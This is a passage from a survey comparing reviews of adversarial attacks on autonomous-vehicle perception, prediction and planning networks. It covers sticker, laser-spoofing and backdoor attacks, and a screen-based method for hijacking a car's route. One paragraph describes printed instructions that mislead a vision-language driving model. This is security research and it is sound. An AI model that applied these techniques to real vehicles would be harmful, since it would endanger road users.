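Architecture is the most useful label for judging whether an attack applies to a particular network. In the table by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, versions of YOLO appear in five of the 21 papers. The lidar detector PointPillars appears in two, as does the end-to-end steering network DAVE-2, counting an extension of it. YOLO is even more dominant in the aerial review.

Several entries in the same column name part of a product, such as Tesla's lane recognition or the lidar network in Baidu's Apollo, rather than an architecture. One entry reads "Kalman Filter in YOLO v3", although a Kalman filter estimates motion and is not a neural network. Any count by architecture underrepresents commercial systems, because outsiders often don't know which network a car uses.

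These labels also go out of date quickly. The newest YOLO in the table is version 5, which still has the objectness score that YOLOv8 lacks. An engineer who saw five YOLO papers in the table might wrongly assume that they covered the current design.

### Task

Perception tasks last longer than network architectures, because a car has to read signs and find its lane whatever network it uses. Chi and colleagues use 11 task labels and report that sign recognition is the most common target. Their labels overlap, because "vehicle detection" can use a camera, a lidar or a radar, but "LiDAR perception" and "radar perception" are separate labels. The researchers also define "camera perception" as covering sign recognition, lane detection and vehicle detection, which have their own labels.

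Khan and colleagues list four papers under sign recognition, three under lane detection and three under depth estimation. Their largest group combines object detection, tracking and classification. They have no category for traffic lights, so their four sign papers include *Rolling Colors*, which attacks traffic lights. Shen and colleagues have a category for traffic lights but none for signs, so they count attacks on stop signs under camera object detection, which has more than 20 attack papers. The three reviews therefore don't give comparable counts of attacks on sign recognition.

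Chi and colleagues also tried to work out which of their four labels matters most. They numbered the options under each label, plotted the 51 papers on three labels at a time, and looked for clear clusters. They concluded that a reader should first ask where the attacker acts (on the vehicle or its surroundings), then whether the attack relies on a sensor or a network, then the task, and finally the form.

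The number of options under each label could produce much of this pattern. The first two labels have two options each, so every paper falls into one of four combinations. There are 11 tasks and 8 forms, which makes 88 combinations, more than the number of papers, so the plot of tasks against forms would look scattered even if both labels were highly informative. The plots are therefore weak evidence about which question a vehicle's designer should ask first.

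### Module

Sorting attacks by module shows which parts of the vehicle researchers have attacked directly. Two of the reviews give counts that readers can compare if they are careful about the units.

| Module | Shen and colleagues, entries | Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, papers |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 56 | 13 |
| End-to-end model | 4 | 7 |
| Localization | 4 | 0 |
| Prediction or planning | 0 | 1 |
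| Chassis or control | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 65 | 21 |

Shen and colleagues publish percentages, so the counts in their column are reconstructed from those percentages and the review's tables. They report that 60.0% of existing works target camera perception and 21.5% target lidar perception. These percentages match 39 and 14 out of 65, but no whole number out of 53 papers gives either one. The total is 65 because they list a paper once for each component it attacks or defends, so a paper that attacks three components counts three times.

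End-to-end models make up 6% of the entries in one review and a third of the papers in the other. The later search dates may explain part of the difference, but the inclusion rule probably matters too. A review that requires a vehicle failure excludes papers that attack a sign detector and report only its output. Attacks on end-to-end models are easier to test for such failures because researchers can let the model drive in a simulator.

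The same rule helps explain why Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found no attacks on localization or control models. They suggest that localization is hard to simulate faithfully and that researchers prefer to attack networks trained on labelled examples, while control models often learn by trial and error. A simpler reason is that many vehicles estimate their position without a neural network, by matching scans or filtering sensor readings, so attacks on those systems don't count as attacks on deep-learning models.

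Zhang and colleagues, who don't require a deep-learning target, list at least eight papers that use patches or lasers to mislead a vehicle's camera- or lidar-based estimate of its own position or movement. The zero therefore doesn't mean that localization is untested or safe.

The prediction and planning categories now contain some attacks too. Zhang and colleagues list three papers on attacks against prediction, two on attacks against perception and prediction together, and one on an attack against planning. Chi and colleagues explain that in some of the attacks on prediction, the attacker drives a nearby car along a path that makes the victim misjudge where that car will go. The victim then swerves to avoid a collision that would not have happened. One team searched only for paths that the attacking car could drive without breaking traffic rules, and its attack caused a collision in a simulator.

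The review by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues includes only one planning paper, which concerns a backdoor. The attackers poisoned the training of a controller meant to ease traffic congestion. The attacker's car could then create a particular combination of speeds and positions that made the victim's car accelerate or brake wrongly and hit the car in front.

The number of attacks on each part of the vehicle can't show which part is most vulnerable, because it measures how many researchers chose that target and succeeded. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues nevertheless take the large number of attacks on object detection and tracking as a sign that this part is the most vulnerable. Object detectors are popular targets partly because anyone can download one and reuse existing attacks on images. To compare vulnerability, researchers would have to attack several modules of one vehicle with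 similar effort and report the failures too.

A count by module also records only where an attack starts. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a false car created with a laser. Even if the false car is too far away to trigger hard braking directly, the tracker may follow it as it moves and the prediction module may predict that it will enter the victim's path, causing the planner to brake hard. The usual count would include this as an attack on perception, although it works only because tracking and prediction pass the error on to the planner.

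### Sensor

Within perception, the reviews differ sharply in how much they cover each sensor. Camera attacks make up 60.0% of the entries in the review by Shen and colleagues but only 17 of the 48 papers, or 35%, in the review by Khan and colleagues. The other papers in the Khan review are 17 on lidar, seven on radar and seven on sensor fusion.

Part of this change may be real, since researchers published many lidar attacks after 2021. But Khan and colleagues also searched for lidar and radar spoofing by name and excluded the years before 2019, when almost all the attack papers in Shen and colleagues' review were about cameras. We can't tell from the totals alone how much of the change came from the research and how much from the different search rules. One could check by applying both reviews' rules to papers from 2019 to 2021, the years both cover.

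### Pipeline stage

Khan and colleagues place 41 of their 48 studies at the input stage, where the attacker changes sensor data before the software processes it. They place seven at the processing stage and six at the fusion stage. The counts add up to 54 because a study can belong to more than one stage.

They interpret the 41 as evidence of a strong bias in the research towards manipulating inputs. Much of this bias follows from the kind of attacker that researchers study. Someone standing beside a road can change only the input that the sensors receive. To interfere elsewhere in the system, an attacker needs access to the training data, the software or its internal messages.

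The boundary between stages is also unclear. *SlowTrack* changes the camera image, which fits the definition of an input attack, but Khan and colleagues cite it as a processing attack because it slows the tracker. The frustum attack likewise begins at the input but exploits the fusion rule. The category can describe either where the attacker interferes or which component fails. Recording these in separate columns would remove the ambiguity and show how often an attack at the input exploits a weakness in a later stage.

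Sorting attacks by stage does help engineers choose defences, because it shows where the attacker interferes. Filtering the camera image can't remove a backdoor planted during training, and checking the training data can't stop a laser attack.

### What happens when the design changes

All four ways of sorting attacks work best for a vehicle with separate networks for separate tasks. Zhang and colleagues exclude end-to-end driving and foundation models (large general-purpose models that some newer designs use) because they consider these architectures unusual. This lets them draw the path of an error from module to module, but their graphs don't cover vehicles without those modules.

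Sorting attacks by task causes a different problem, because a reviewer may have to choose a task that the vehicle doesn't perform. Chi and colleagues file the painted-line attack of Boloor and colleagues under lane detection, although the networks under attack produced driving commands and no separate map of lanes. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues classify the same attack as end-to-end. That label describes the design more accurately but is less specific about what went wrong, since an end-to-end car might leave the road because it misread the lane, missed an obstacle or chose a bad manoeuvre.

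Attacks that use printed instructions to a vision-language model are even harder to classify. In Burbano and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o could read the signs but made the wrong decision, so calling this a perception error would be misleading. None of Chi and colleagues' 11 tasks covers following written instructions. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues' categories might cover this attack, because they include multimodal language models among end-to-end designs and wrong decisions among results. Under Khan and colleagues' definition of stages, it would be an input attack, like a sticker on a stop sign.

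## How the reviews sort attacks by vehicle system and scenario

Whether a network's wrong output causes a crash depends on the rest of the software, the car's speed and the road ahead. Some reviews therefore also record which vehicle and driving software the researchers attacked, and what situation the attack needs.

### Vehicles and driving software

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues count 18 papers on cars and three on drones among the 21 they review. One of the drone papers also covers cars, so 19 papers involve cars. None of the 21 covers trucks, buses, ships or spacecraft.

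The review also lists the system attacked in each paper, and the table counts the papers for each system. A driving agent is a program that drives a simulated car. The rows total 23 because one paper, on adaptive cruise control, is counted in three of them.

| System under attack | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baidu's Apollo | 9 |
| Driving agents in the CARLA simulator | 5 |
| Openpilot | 2 |
| Tesla's driver assistance | 2 |
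| Small drones | 2 |
| Other simulators | 3 |

Only four entries name a real vehicle, two of them Teslas and two small drones. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues explain that simulation is cheaper, faster and safer, and that a simulator records details that may not be available from a real car. Their entries slightly understate the physical testing, because the dirty-road study is listed only under a simulator, although Sato and colleagues also ran a test on a real Toyota Camry.

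The name "Apollo" covers quite different test set-ups. The stop-sign study by Wang and colleagues, one of the nine papers, took only its planner from Apollo. It used a general-purpose tracker and a speed controller of a type used in Openpilot, and its detection rates came from video the team filmed on a real road.

Such differences can decide whether an attack works. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo uses its neural network for prediction only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, it relies mainly on the lanes to predict where a vehicle will go. Apollo also smooths each object's recorded path, and may make no prediction for an object that barely moves. In one published attack, objects placed around a parked car cause small lidar errors. These errors lead a prediction network to make a false prediction, which causes the victim vehicle to brake.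 Apollo would make no prediction for the parked car, so the attack would probably fail against Apollo.

### One kind of sensor or several

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also mark whether each system combines different kinds of sensor. Ten of the 21 do, and they take this as evidence that multi-sensor fusion leaves vehicles vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, cover 59 attacks on object detection or localization, and researchers had evaluated only four of them against sensor fusion.

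Much of the gap arises because the first review often bases the label on the vehicle rather than the part under attack. Apollo uses cameras and lidar, so all nine Apollo papers count as multi-sensor. They include *Rolling Colors*, in which a laser changes the apparent colour of a traffic light. Lidar can't detect that colour, so the attack didn't have to overcome a second sensor.

The multi-sensor label is also inconsistent. The Tesla Model X that braked for projected pedestrians counts as multi-sensor, while the Tesla Model S that followed false lane marks counts as single-sensor. So the ten papers don't amount to ten attacks that defeated fusion. The altered traffic cone, which camera and lidar networks both failed to detect at the same time, is much better evidence that an attacker can defeat fusion.

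### Conditions an attack needs

The scenario category in the review by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues covers the conditions that must hold for an attack to succeed. It has one branch for unconstrained attacks and three for constrained ones. The examples in the table fit the definitions.

| Condition | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Road | The attack needs a change to the road itself | False marks where the real lane lines stop |
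| Objects and cars | Something must stand or drive in a particular place | A billboard at the roadside |
| Driving condition | Nothing physical changes, but the vehicle must be in a certain situation | A car approaching a traffic light |
| No constraints | The paper gives no special condition | A car driving |

Four papers have only the entry "AVs driving" (AVs are autonomous vehicles), though two of their attacks clearly need more. The dirty-road attack needs a patch on the road, and the first billboard backdoor needs a billboard. Two other billboard attacks have the entry "AVs driving past a roadside billboard". The missing conditions appear in a separate category, the attacked target, which was among the categories the assessors disagreed about most at first. Anyone who wants to know what an attacker must arrange has to read both columns.

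The review also separates attacks designed to cause a particular error in a particular situation from attacks that cause an arbitrary error, after which researchers observe what the vehicle does. It lists 14 papers in the first group and five in the second, with one paper in both, and calls the first approach clearly more effective. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the review included only papers that reported a vehicle failure. One paper in the second group, *SlowTrack*, reported crashes in 95% of simulated runs.

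Zhang and colleagues record the scene more coarsely, as indoors or outdoors. The distinction matters for drones that point a camera at the ground and estimate their movement from how the picture shifts. Projected light can create features that seem to stand still, which makes the drone drift. The effect is strongest indoors and at low altitude.

The finer conditions appear in that review as "scenario-dependent" steps between an error and the vehicle's plan. At least ten of its 34 attack types include such a step. A false obstacle straight ahead makes almost any car brake, but a delayed detection matters only if something is approaching fast enough. A hidden road sign matters only if the car has no map showing the sign. Researchers usually demonstrate sign attacks on stop signs, where the danger is obvious, and Zhang and colleagues note that other signs have been studied much less.

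### From a false car to the brakes

These steps are links in the error propagation graph, which Zhang and colleagues use to trace each attack to its physical consequences. One link can start from several nodes, as in the traffic cone example, where the fused system misses the cone only if the camera and lidar networks both miss it.

A node can record an error's precision, its continuity from frame to frame, its size, whether it changes over time, whether the victim is moving, and how far from the victim the effect occurs.

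The false car created with a laser can trigger the brakes in two ways. In the first, the lidar network detects the false car, the fused system accepts the detection because it gives the lidar more weight than the camera, and the planner brakes hard. The false car must appear close for this to work, which is difficult because the laser has to imitate the dense set of points that a nearby car returns.

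The second path goes through tracking, which requires at least medium continuity, and prediction, which requires high continuity. Suppose the false car appears 25 metres ahead and the gap seems to shrink by 5 metres a second. The predicted gap after three seconds is 10 metres, so the planner may brake even though no point ever appeared that close.

Precision matters because a jump in the false pattern between scans looks like motion. In the laboratory tests on an older lidar, the whole pattern jumped by about 35 centimetres between scans. At ten scans a second, that jump looks like a speed of 3.5 metres a second, which is most of the closing speed in the example. A tracker that averages over many scans would reduce the error, but the attacker would then have to maintain the false pattern for longer.

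Zhang and colleagues consider the second path achievable with existing equipment, but they argue this from separate results and did not test it with a laser. The closest evidence is the simulated frustum attack by Hallyburton and colleagues, in which false points led a tracker to predict a collision. The road tests at 60 kilometres per hour used a false wall, so they don't show that an attacker can make a false car move convincingly.

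The graphs also suggested new attacks, and the team tried three of them on recorded driving data by inserting the errors directly:

- Relabelling a nearby car as a motorcycle for half a second made the tracker drop the car's history, and the new track was too short for a prediction.
- Delaying the lidar data by one second made a fusion network miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead.
- Shifting the victim's estimated position by less than a metre made the prediction network expect another vehicle to accelerate towards it.

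Each result is a single example that shows the software passes the error on, but not that an attacker could cause the error on a road.

The 15 specialists each checked a graph for a paper they had written or knew well. On each of six aspects of correctness, at least 90% rated the graph correct or largely correct. Only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represent uncertainty. This is the graphs' main weakness for judging risk, because a path with a 5% chance of success looks the same as one with a 95% chance if both meet the written conditions.

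### What 90% success per frame means

Zhang and colleagues rate an error's continuity no higher than medium if the attack succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames. But attacks with the same average success rate can differ widely in how often they succeed in consecutive frames. If frames were independent, an attack with a 90% success rate would have only about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of succeeding ten times in a row. In practice, successes and failures tend to come in runs because neighbouring frames show almost the same view in the same light. At 20 frames a second, a car travelling at 30 miles per hour moves only 67 centimetres between frames. An attack that works in every frame on nine days out of ten, and in no frame on the tenth because the light is wrong, averages 90% and has a 90% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. An attack that always fails at one particular distance, which the car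 passes in one frame out of ten, also averages 90% but never succeeds ten times in a row.

Tracking changes the result again. It helps a hiding attack that begins before the tracker registers the object and hinders one that begins afterward. Suppose an attack hides the object in 90% of frames, independently, and the tracker registers an object after three detections in a row. The chance of three detections in a row somewhere in ten frames is about 0.7%, so the object stays unregistered through those frames about 99.3% of the time. If the tracker has already registered the object and keeps a lost one for 30 frames, the attack must succeed in about 30 frames in a row, which has a probability of 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

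Zhang and colleagues treat an error as more continuous when tracking is involved. This rule suits appearing attacks, because the tracker keeps the false object in place between successful attempts. It doesn't suit hiding attacks on an object that the tracker already follows, because, as they note, trackers tolerate occasional missed detections.

Its representative graph for sign attacks also rates the error's continuity as high and shows the error leading to a broken traffic rule. But in the paper by Eykholt and colleagues, one of the five behind that graph, the stickers fooled the classifiers in fewer than 90% of video frames, so the error would start at medium continuity under the 90% rule.

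### Stop signs that the detector missed and the car obeyed

The simulated stop-sign tests show how much this matters. Wang and colleagues argue that a model-level test leaves out the driving software that follows the detector, the scenario (such as the speed limit and where the sign stands), and the vehicle's physical behaviour, including its braking distance and the point where the stop line disappears below the camera's view. The taxonomy by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues has categories for the software and the scenario but none for braking distance or speed.

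Wang and colleagues put full-size printed signs at the roadside and filmed them from the driving lane, at distances from 45 metres down to 4, whereas earlier researchers had filmed attacked signs while moving straight towards them. They measured each detection rate on at least 400 frames. None of the three attacks' developers could supply source code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt two of the attacks and used sign images from the developers of the third. One rebuilt attack had a success rate of 61.0% in the original set-up, close to the published 63.5%.

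The table uses the paper's abbreviations for the attacks. RP2 is the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues.

| Detector | Attack | Model-level success | Runs in which the car passed the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | RP2 | 71.2% | 0 of 30 |
| YOLOv3 | SIB | 53.1% | 0 of 30 |
| YOLOv3 | FTE | 53.3% | 0 of 30 |
| YOLOv5 | FTE | 41.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 5.2% | 0 of 30 |

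Each row combines ten runs at each of three speeds. If ten runs produce no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Pooling all 150 runs would lower that limit to about 2%, if the attacks and speeds were similar enough to combine.

The detection rates at each distance explain the first row. RP2 lowered YOLOv2's detection rate only within 10 metres of the sign, from 100% to 90% at first and to 58.2% in the last metre filmed. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one. The attack therefore took effect only after a car at 30 miles per hour should have started braking.

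The simulation dropped each detection independently, so long runs of misses were rarer than they would be on a real road, and the violation rate of zero could be too optimistic. However, most of the hiding attacks also failed when Wang, Xie and colleagues tested commercial cars with real signs and real sequences of frames, and those tests did not assume that misses were independent.

Those tests also show why "commercial car" is too broad a category, since one attack always worked against a particular function. Most of the others probably failed because of sign memory, which is a software design choice. A manufacturer could change it in an update without changing the detector, so the attack success rate measured on the detector would stay the same.

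Wang and colleagues' redesigned attack, SysAdv, made the simulated car run stop signs. The earlier attacks had failed largely because their designers had optimized them for the wrong part of the car's approach to the sign, a mistake an attacker can correct.

### Pedestrians who walk with the car

Two studies from 2026 tested attackers that move with the victim, which keeps the perturbation in view for longer. Both were closed-loop, meaning the car's reaction to each frame determined what its camera saw next.

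In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tried to make a simulated car stop for a stop sign that wasn't there. They hid a stop-sign perturbation in a picture of a red camellia and put the picture on pedestrians' T-shirts. The picture was too small on one shirt, so they also split it between two pedestrians, who lined up so that the halves joined when seen from the car. The pedestrians either stood still on the pavement or walked at about the car's speed.

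The team optimized the picture on YOLOv5 as a surrogate, which detected a false stop sign 32.57% of the time, compared with 0.66% for the plain flower. They targeted SimLingo, a CARLA driving agent that uses a language model to interpret the camera image. SimLingo was the only one of 27 available agents that obeyed stop signs properly, so the result may not apply to the others.

The team ran each setting ten times at a junction where they had removed the real stop sign. A run counted as a success only if the car came to a complete stop and the agent reported a stop sign as it stopped.

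| Shirts | One pedestrian, standing or walking | Two standing | Two walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized picture | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Plain camellia | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| No picture | 0 | 0 | 1 |

There is strong evidence that the pedestrians' movement matters. The team also tried each half of the two pictures separately, bringing the number of shirt designs for pairs to seven. Across all seven, walking pairs stopped the car in 19 of 70 runs and standing pairs in none of 70. A single pedestrian never stopped the car, although the agent often reported stop signs.

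The evidence that the optimized perturbation helped is weak. If it added nothing to the plain flower, a gap at least as large as five successes to three would still occur by chance about 65% of the time. The plain flower also produced a higher ratio of reported stop signs to reported pedestrians (25.55, against 13.93 for the optimized picture). The optimized picture's large advantage on YOLOv5 thus mostly disappeared on the real target. The agent already tended to report stop signs at that junction, averaging six per run with no pedestrians in sight.

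The 2024 taxonomy's scenario scheme would probably put both standing and walking pedestrians under "objects and cars". That category is based on what the attacker places, not how long it stays in view, yet in this experiment movement made the difference between no stops and 19. The continuity attribute in the error propagation graph covers persistence, but Zhang and colleagues exclude end-to-end agents such as SimLingo from their review.

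### A lead car that changes the route

In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to lead a car to a destination of the attacker's choice without a crash. The attacker drives ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of the attacking car. A rear-facing camera shows how the victim responds, and software chooses among images prepared for five steering directions. If the victim starts to turn left and the attacker wants it to go straight, the screen switches to an image that steers it right.

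To prepare an image δ, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{\delta_b,\,\delta_s}\;L\big(f\big((x+\delta_b)\odot(1-m)+\delta\odot m,\; s+\delta_s\big)\big)$$

Here x is the camera image, m marks the screen, and s is the victim's other inputs, such as its navigation target. L falls as the predicted path approaches the one the attacker wants. The inner maximization finds small changes to the background (δ_b) and the other inputs (δ_s) that make the image on the screen fail, and the outer minimization adjusts that image to work despite them. Unlike expectation over transformation, which optimizes for the average view, this method optimizes for difficult ones.

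The team took 13 ordinary routes in CARLA and gave each route three alternatives, with wrong turns at one, two or three junctions. A hijacking counted as successful if the victim came within about 6 metres of the attacker's destination before a time limit. The targets were SimLingo and TCP, a smaller agent that also predicts a path from the camera image.

| Junctions | SimLingo | TCP |
|---|---|---|
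| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| All routes | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

With the two agents combined, the success rate fell from 96% at one junction to 77% at three. On some routes, the attack failed because the simulator crashed, a red light separated the two cars, or the road was too narrow for them. These failures had little to do with the victim's resistance.

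Sun and colleagues report no simulated runs with the same lead car and a blank screen. Such runs would show how much of the effect came from the images, since some agents may follow a vehicle in front anyway. The main tests also assumed that the attacker had the victim's model or a similar one. Images made for one version of TCP did work on two others, with the victim completing 79% to 100% of the attacker's route, but the team tested only four routes.

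On one randomly chosen route, the victim car completed the attacker's route in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and light. Heavy rain blurred the screen in two of the failures, and a low sun changed its colours in the third. The hijacked cars ran no red lights, but at two of five stop signs they did not make the second stop that the law requires of a following car.

How well a defence appears to work here depends on how success is defined. A filter that smooths sharp detail in the camera image cut successful hijackings of TCP from 13 of 14 one-junction routes to nine. In the four additional attacks counted as failures, however, the victim completed 98% to 99% of the attacker's route before drifting away, so a passenger would still have ended up in the wrong place.

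The physical test was much simpler than the simulation. A small model car, programmed to go straight, drove indoors behind another that carried a phone as its screen. The left-turn image changed its steering to an average of 20.5 degrees left, and the right-turn image to 13.1 degrees right. In a second room, the right-turn image produced 10.0 degrees. The model car had no destination, so the test shows that the images can steer a real camera-driven vehicle, but not that they can override one navigating to a destination.

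## Where the classification schemes disagree

The reviews often sort the same attack differently, and some include attacks that others leave out. The table shows how five schemes treat three attacks: the altered traffic cone that camera and lidar networks both miss, the 2019 laser attack by Cao, Zhou and colleagues that injects false points into a lidar, and a printed patch on a car's roof that hides the car from a detector in a drone's images. Earlier sections introduced four of the schemes. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the source of the fifth and older scheme, surveys attacks on a car's sensors, cloud services and neural networks.

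"Inferred" means that the review doesn't list the attack, so the entry is based on the review's stated rules or its treatment of similar attacks.

| Review | Altered traffic cone | Laser injection into lidar | Roof patch against an aerial detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues | Perception; multi-sensor system; crash into the cone | Perception; multi-sensor system; emergency braking or freezing | Out of scope, no vehicle failure (inferred) |
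| Khan and colleagues | Fusion; trajectory prediction; physical adversarial object; hiding | Lidar; point cloud generation; signal spoofing; appearing | Out of scope, no road vehicle under attack (inferred) |
| Chi and colleagues | Environment (inferred); network; fusion perception; adversarial object | Victim vehicle; sensor; lidar perception; optical method (inferred) | Environment; network; vehicle detection; patch, if in scope (inferred) |
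| Deng and colleagues | Adversarial; evasion (inferred) | Adversarial; evasion; 3D object detection; white-box | Adversarial; evasion; object detection, if in scope (inferred) |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Ground-level scene; no medium for a changed shape (inferred) | Non-contact; no category for lidar (inferred) | Flat printed patch; contact; aerial images |

The oddest entry in Khan and colleagues' table of attack methods is the cone, which they list under "trajectory prediction" without giving a reason. The cone attacks the earlier step of object detection, and a car can't predict a path for an object it never detects. Their text also cites the cone paper twice, once as a physical adversarial object and once as signal spoofing, although the attacker sends no signal. Anyone who looked up object detection in the table would miss one of the best-known attacks on it.

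### Whether a sensor attack counts

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues leave out attacks that corrupt a sensor's data without exploiting a neural network, because they can't attribute the resulting failure to a vulnerable model. Chi and colleagues include these attacks, arguing that a driving system consists of sensors as well as networks, so an attacker can bypass the model and mislead the system's decisions by interfering with data collection.

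The two rules can be compared on the attack by Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, which removes lidar points before they reach any network. It is not among the first review's 21 papers, but Chi and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both include it.

Deng and colleagues take a third approach, with separate tables for "physical" attacks, which jam or spoof sensors, and "adversarial" attacks, which target neural networks. They separate the two because an attacker needs to know the hardware but not the network to attack a sensor, and because the defences differ. They recommend redundant sensors and random timing against physical attacks, and judge that most existing defences against adversarial attacks are unsuitable for cars.

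Chi and colleagues object to this use of "physical", which they reserve for anything an attacker does in the real world. Their objection is about terminology. The "adversarial" table in Deng and colleagues lists "real world" as the test setting for five evasion attacks, including the stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, and a reader who knows this can translate one scheme into the other.

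Laser attacks pose a deeper problem. Deng and colleagues list simple false echoes as physical attacks, but they put a laser attack with optimized points in the adversarial table. Their description fits the 2019 attack by Cao, Zhou and colleagues, who had to optimize only because their equipment could inject few points. With the better equipment of later teams, the attack would not need optimizing and would move to the physical table, although the car would still brake for a false obstacle.

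Whether a classification includes sensor attacks affects the conclusions drawn from it. Including them is better for judging whether a car is safe, since that judgment has to account for lidar points that an attack removes. Someone deciding whether to retrain a network can reasonably ignore the removed points, because training can't bring them back.

### Wrong output or wrong driving

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues count something as an attack only if it makes the vehicle misbehave. Khan and colleagues require only that researchers have shown the attack to be feasible in a simulator, on a dataset or in the physical world. The attack goals they record are all perception errors: misclassified objects, missed or mistracked objects, and misread lanes.

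Muller and colleagues (2022) projected light to make a tracker misplace an object's bounding box, and three reviews treat their paper differently. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues excluded it because it reported no system-level failure. Khan and colleagues include it under detection and tracking, while Chi and colleagues include it under trajectory prediction, a label they also use for tracking.

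The main argument for the stricter rule is that many wrong outputs turn out to be harmless, as the simulated stop-sign tests showed. The looser rule covers more research, since few teams can afford to run a whole vehicle. Deng and colleagues use the looser rule but warn that fooling one sensor or model may not produce a wrong control decision, and they call for attacks on complete driving systems.

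Their survey also shows that "success" can mean many things under a looser rule. They report that one altered stop sign fooled Faster R-CNN in 87% of targeted attempts and 93% of untargeted ones. Patches from another method cut a classifier's accuracy from 86.7% to 17.2%, and a billboard changed a network's steering prediction by up to 19.17 degrees. None of these figures measures wrong manoeuvres, and they can't be converted into one another. From their own material, Chi and colleagues similarly conclude that the usual attack success rate is insufficient to express complex physical consequences, and they propose assessing risk separately.

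The roof patch fits neither standard well. A drone that fails to detect a car keeps flying normally, but it has failed if its job was to find the car. The stricter review defines a failure as a deviation from functional or safety requirements, which could include a failed search. In practice, its reviewers excluded a paper by Fu and colleagues (2022) on an attack against drone trackers because it reported no system-level failure. In surveillance, the wrong output is itself the harm, so a rule designed for cars would exclude most of the relevant research.

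### What "scenario" refers to

The reviews use similar words for quite different things. The table shows what each term means and how it applies to the traffic cone.

| Term | Meaning | Traffic cone |
|---|---|---|
| Attack scenario (Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues) | Conditions the attack needs | A car on a single-lane road |
| Attack scene (Chi and colleagues) | Whether the attacker acts on the victim vehicle or its environment | Environment (inferred) |
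| Scene, as an attack form (Chi and colleagues) | Several objects or road users in a planned arrangement | Does not apply |
| Evaluation environment (Khan and colleagues) | Simulator, recorded data or real world | Includes simulation and KITTI data |
| Experiment setting (Deng and colleagues) | Digital dataset, simulation or real world | Not listed |

This disagreement is almost entirely about words. The conditions an attack needs and the place where researchers tested it are separate facts, and a good database would have a column for each. A reader could still go wrong by comparing the columns, because "real world" means that someone built the attack, while "single-lane road" describes when an engineer should worry about it.

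The test-setting label can mislead if a review allows only one value per paper. Deng and colleagues label *DeepBillboard* "digital dataset", although Zhou, Li and colleagues also put their pattern on a real billboard and filmed it from a moving car. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues excluded the paper from their review because a human drove the car, so neither review records the physical test. Khan and colleagues avoid the problem by using separate columns for simulators, datasets and real-world conditions.

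### What the attacker knows

Khan and colleagues give each attack one label for the attacker's knowledge: white-box, grey-box or black-box. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues use two labels, one for knowledge of the network and one for knowledge of the system around it. The usual combination in their review is a white-box network inside a black-box system. Separate labels make sense because an attacker may have downloaded a copy of the network without knowing anything about the tracker or the brakes.

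The review's definitions don't quite allow a black-box system to contain a network the attacker fully knows. The review defines a black-box system as one whose internal components the attacker can't see, and the network is one of those components. The label works only if "system" means everything except the network. This matters for the review's advice that carmakers should not rely on secrecy about the vehicle to protect it. The evidence supports that advice for the rest of the software but not for the network, since 17 of the 21 papers assumed full knowledge of the model.

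Chi and colleagues label the cone a black-box attack in their review, as they do the attacks in all 51 of their papers. They reason that carmakers keep their networks secret, so an attacker would develop the attack on an open-source equivalent. Their label describes the attacker's position on a real road, while the two-label scheme describes the experiment, in which Cao, Wang and colleagues had full access to the networks they fooled. The cone would work as a black-box attack only if it also fooled networks it wasn't developed on. The best evidence on such transfer is that altered toy cars fooled other pairs of networks about 75% of the time.

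The schemes differ most on lidar attacks. Khan and colleagues classify the point-removal attack as white-box, which they define as having full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture, parameters and gradients. However, the attacker needs to know the lidar's firing pattern and the software's minimum distance, but not the model's gradients. Deng and colleagues instead classify physical attacks on sensors as black-box because the attacker doesn't need to know the network.

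The choice of rule for labelling attacks black-box or white-box reverses one finding. Khan and colleagues conclude that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras, while lidar and radar attacks rely on white-box assumptions. Under the rule of Deng and colleagues, many of those lidar attacks would count as black-box. A manufacturer who took the original finding literally might keep the network secret to protect the lidar, but an attacker who removes points from the lidar data doesn't need to know the network. Recording the attacker's knowledge of the sensor, the network and the remaining software in three separate columns would prevent this mistake.

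### How common attacks on fusion are

Khan and colleagues classify seven of 48 papers (15%) as attacks on sensor fusion, and call fusion the least examined part of perception. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues classify ten of 21 papers (48%) as attacks on multi-sensor systems.

The two reviews have six papers in common, so one can check whether they disagree about the papers or only chose different ones.

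| Paper | Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Altered traffic cone | Multi-sensor | Fusion |
| Laser injection into lidar | Multi-sensor | Lidar |
| *SlowTrack* | Multi-sensor | Camera |
| *Rolling Colors* | Multi-sensor | Camera |
| Dirty-road patch | Single-sensor | Camera |
| False lane marks on a Tesla's route | Single-sensor | Camera |

Of the same six papers, one review classifies four as multi-sensor attacks and the other classifies only one that way. In the three papers the reviews disagree on, the attack changed data from only one kind of sensor, but the researchers tested its effect in Apollo, which uses several kinds.

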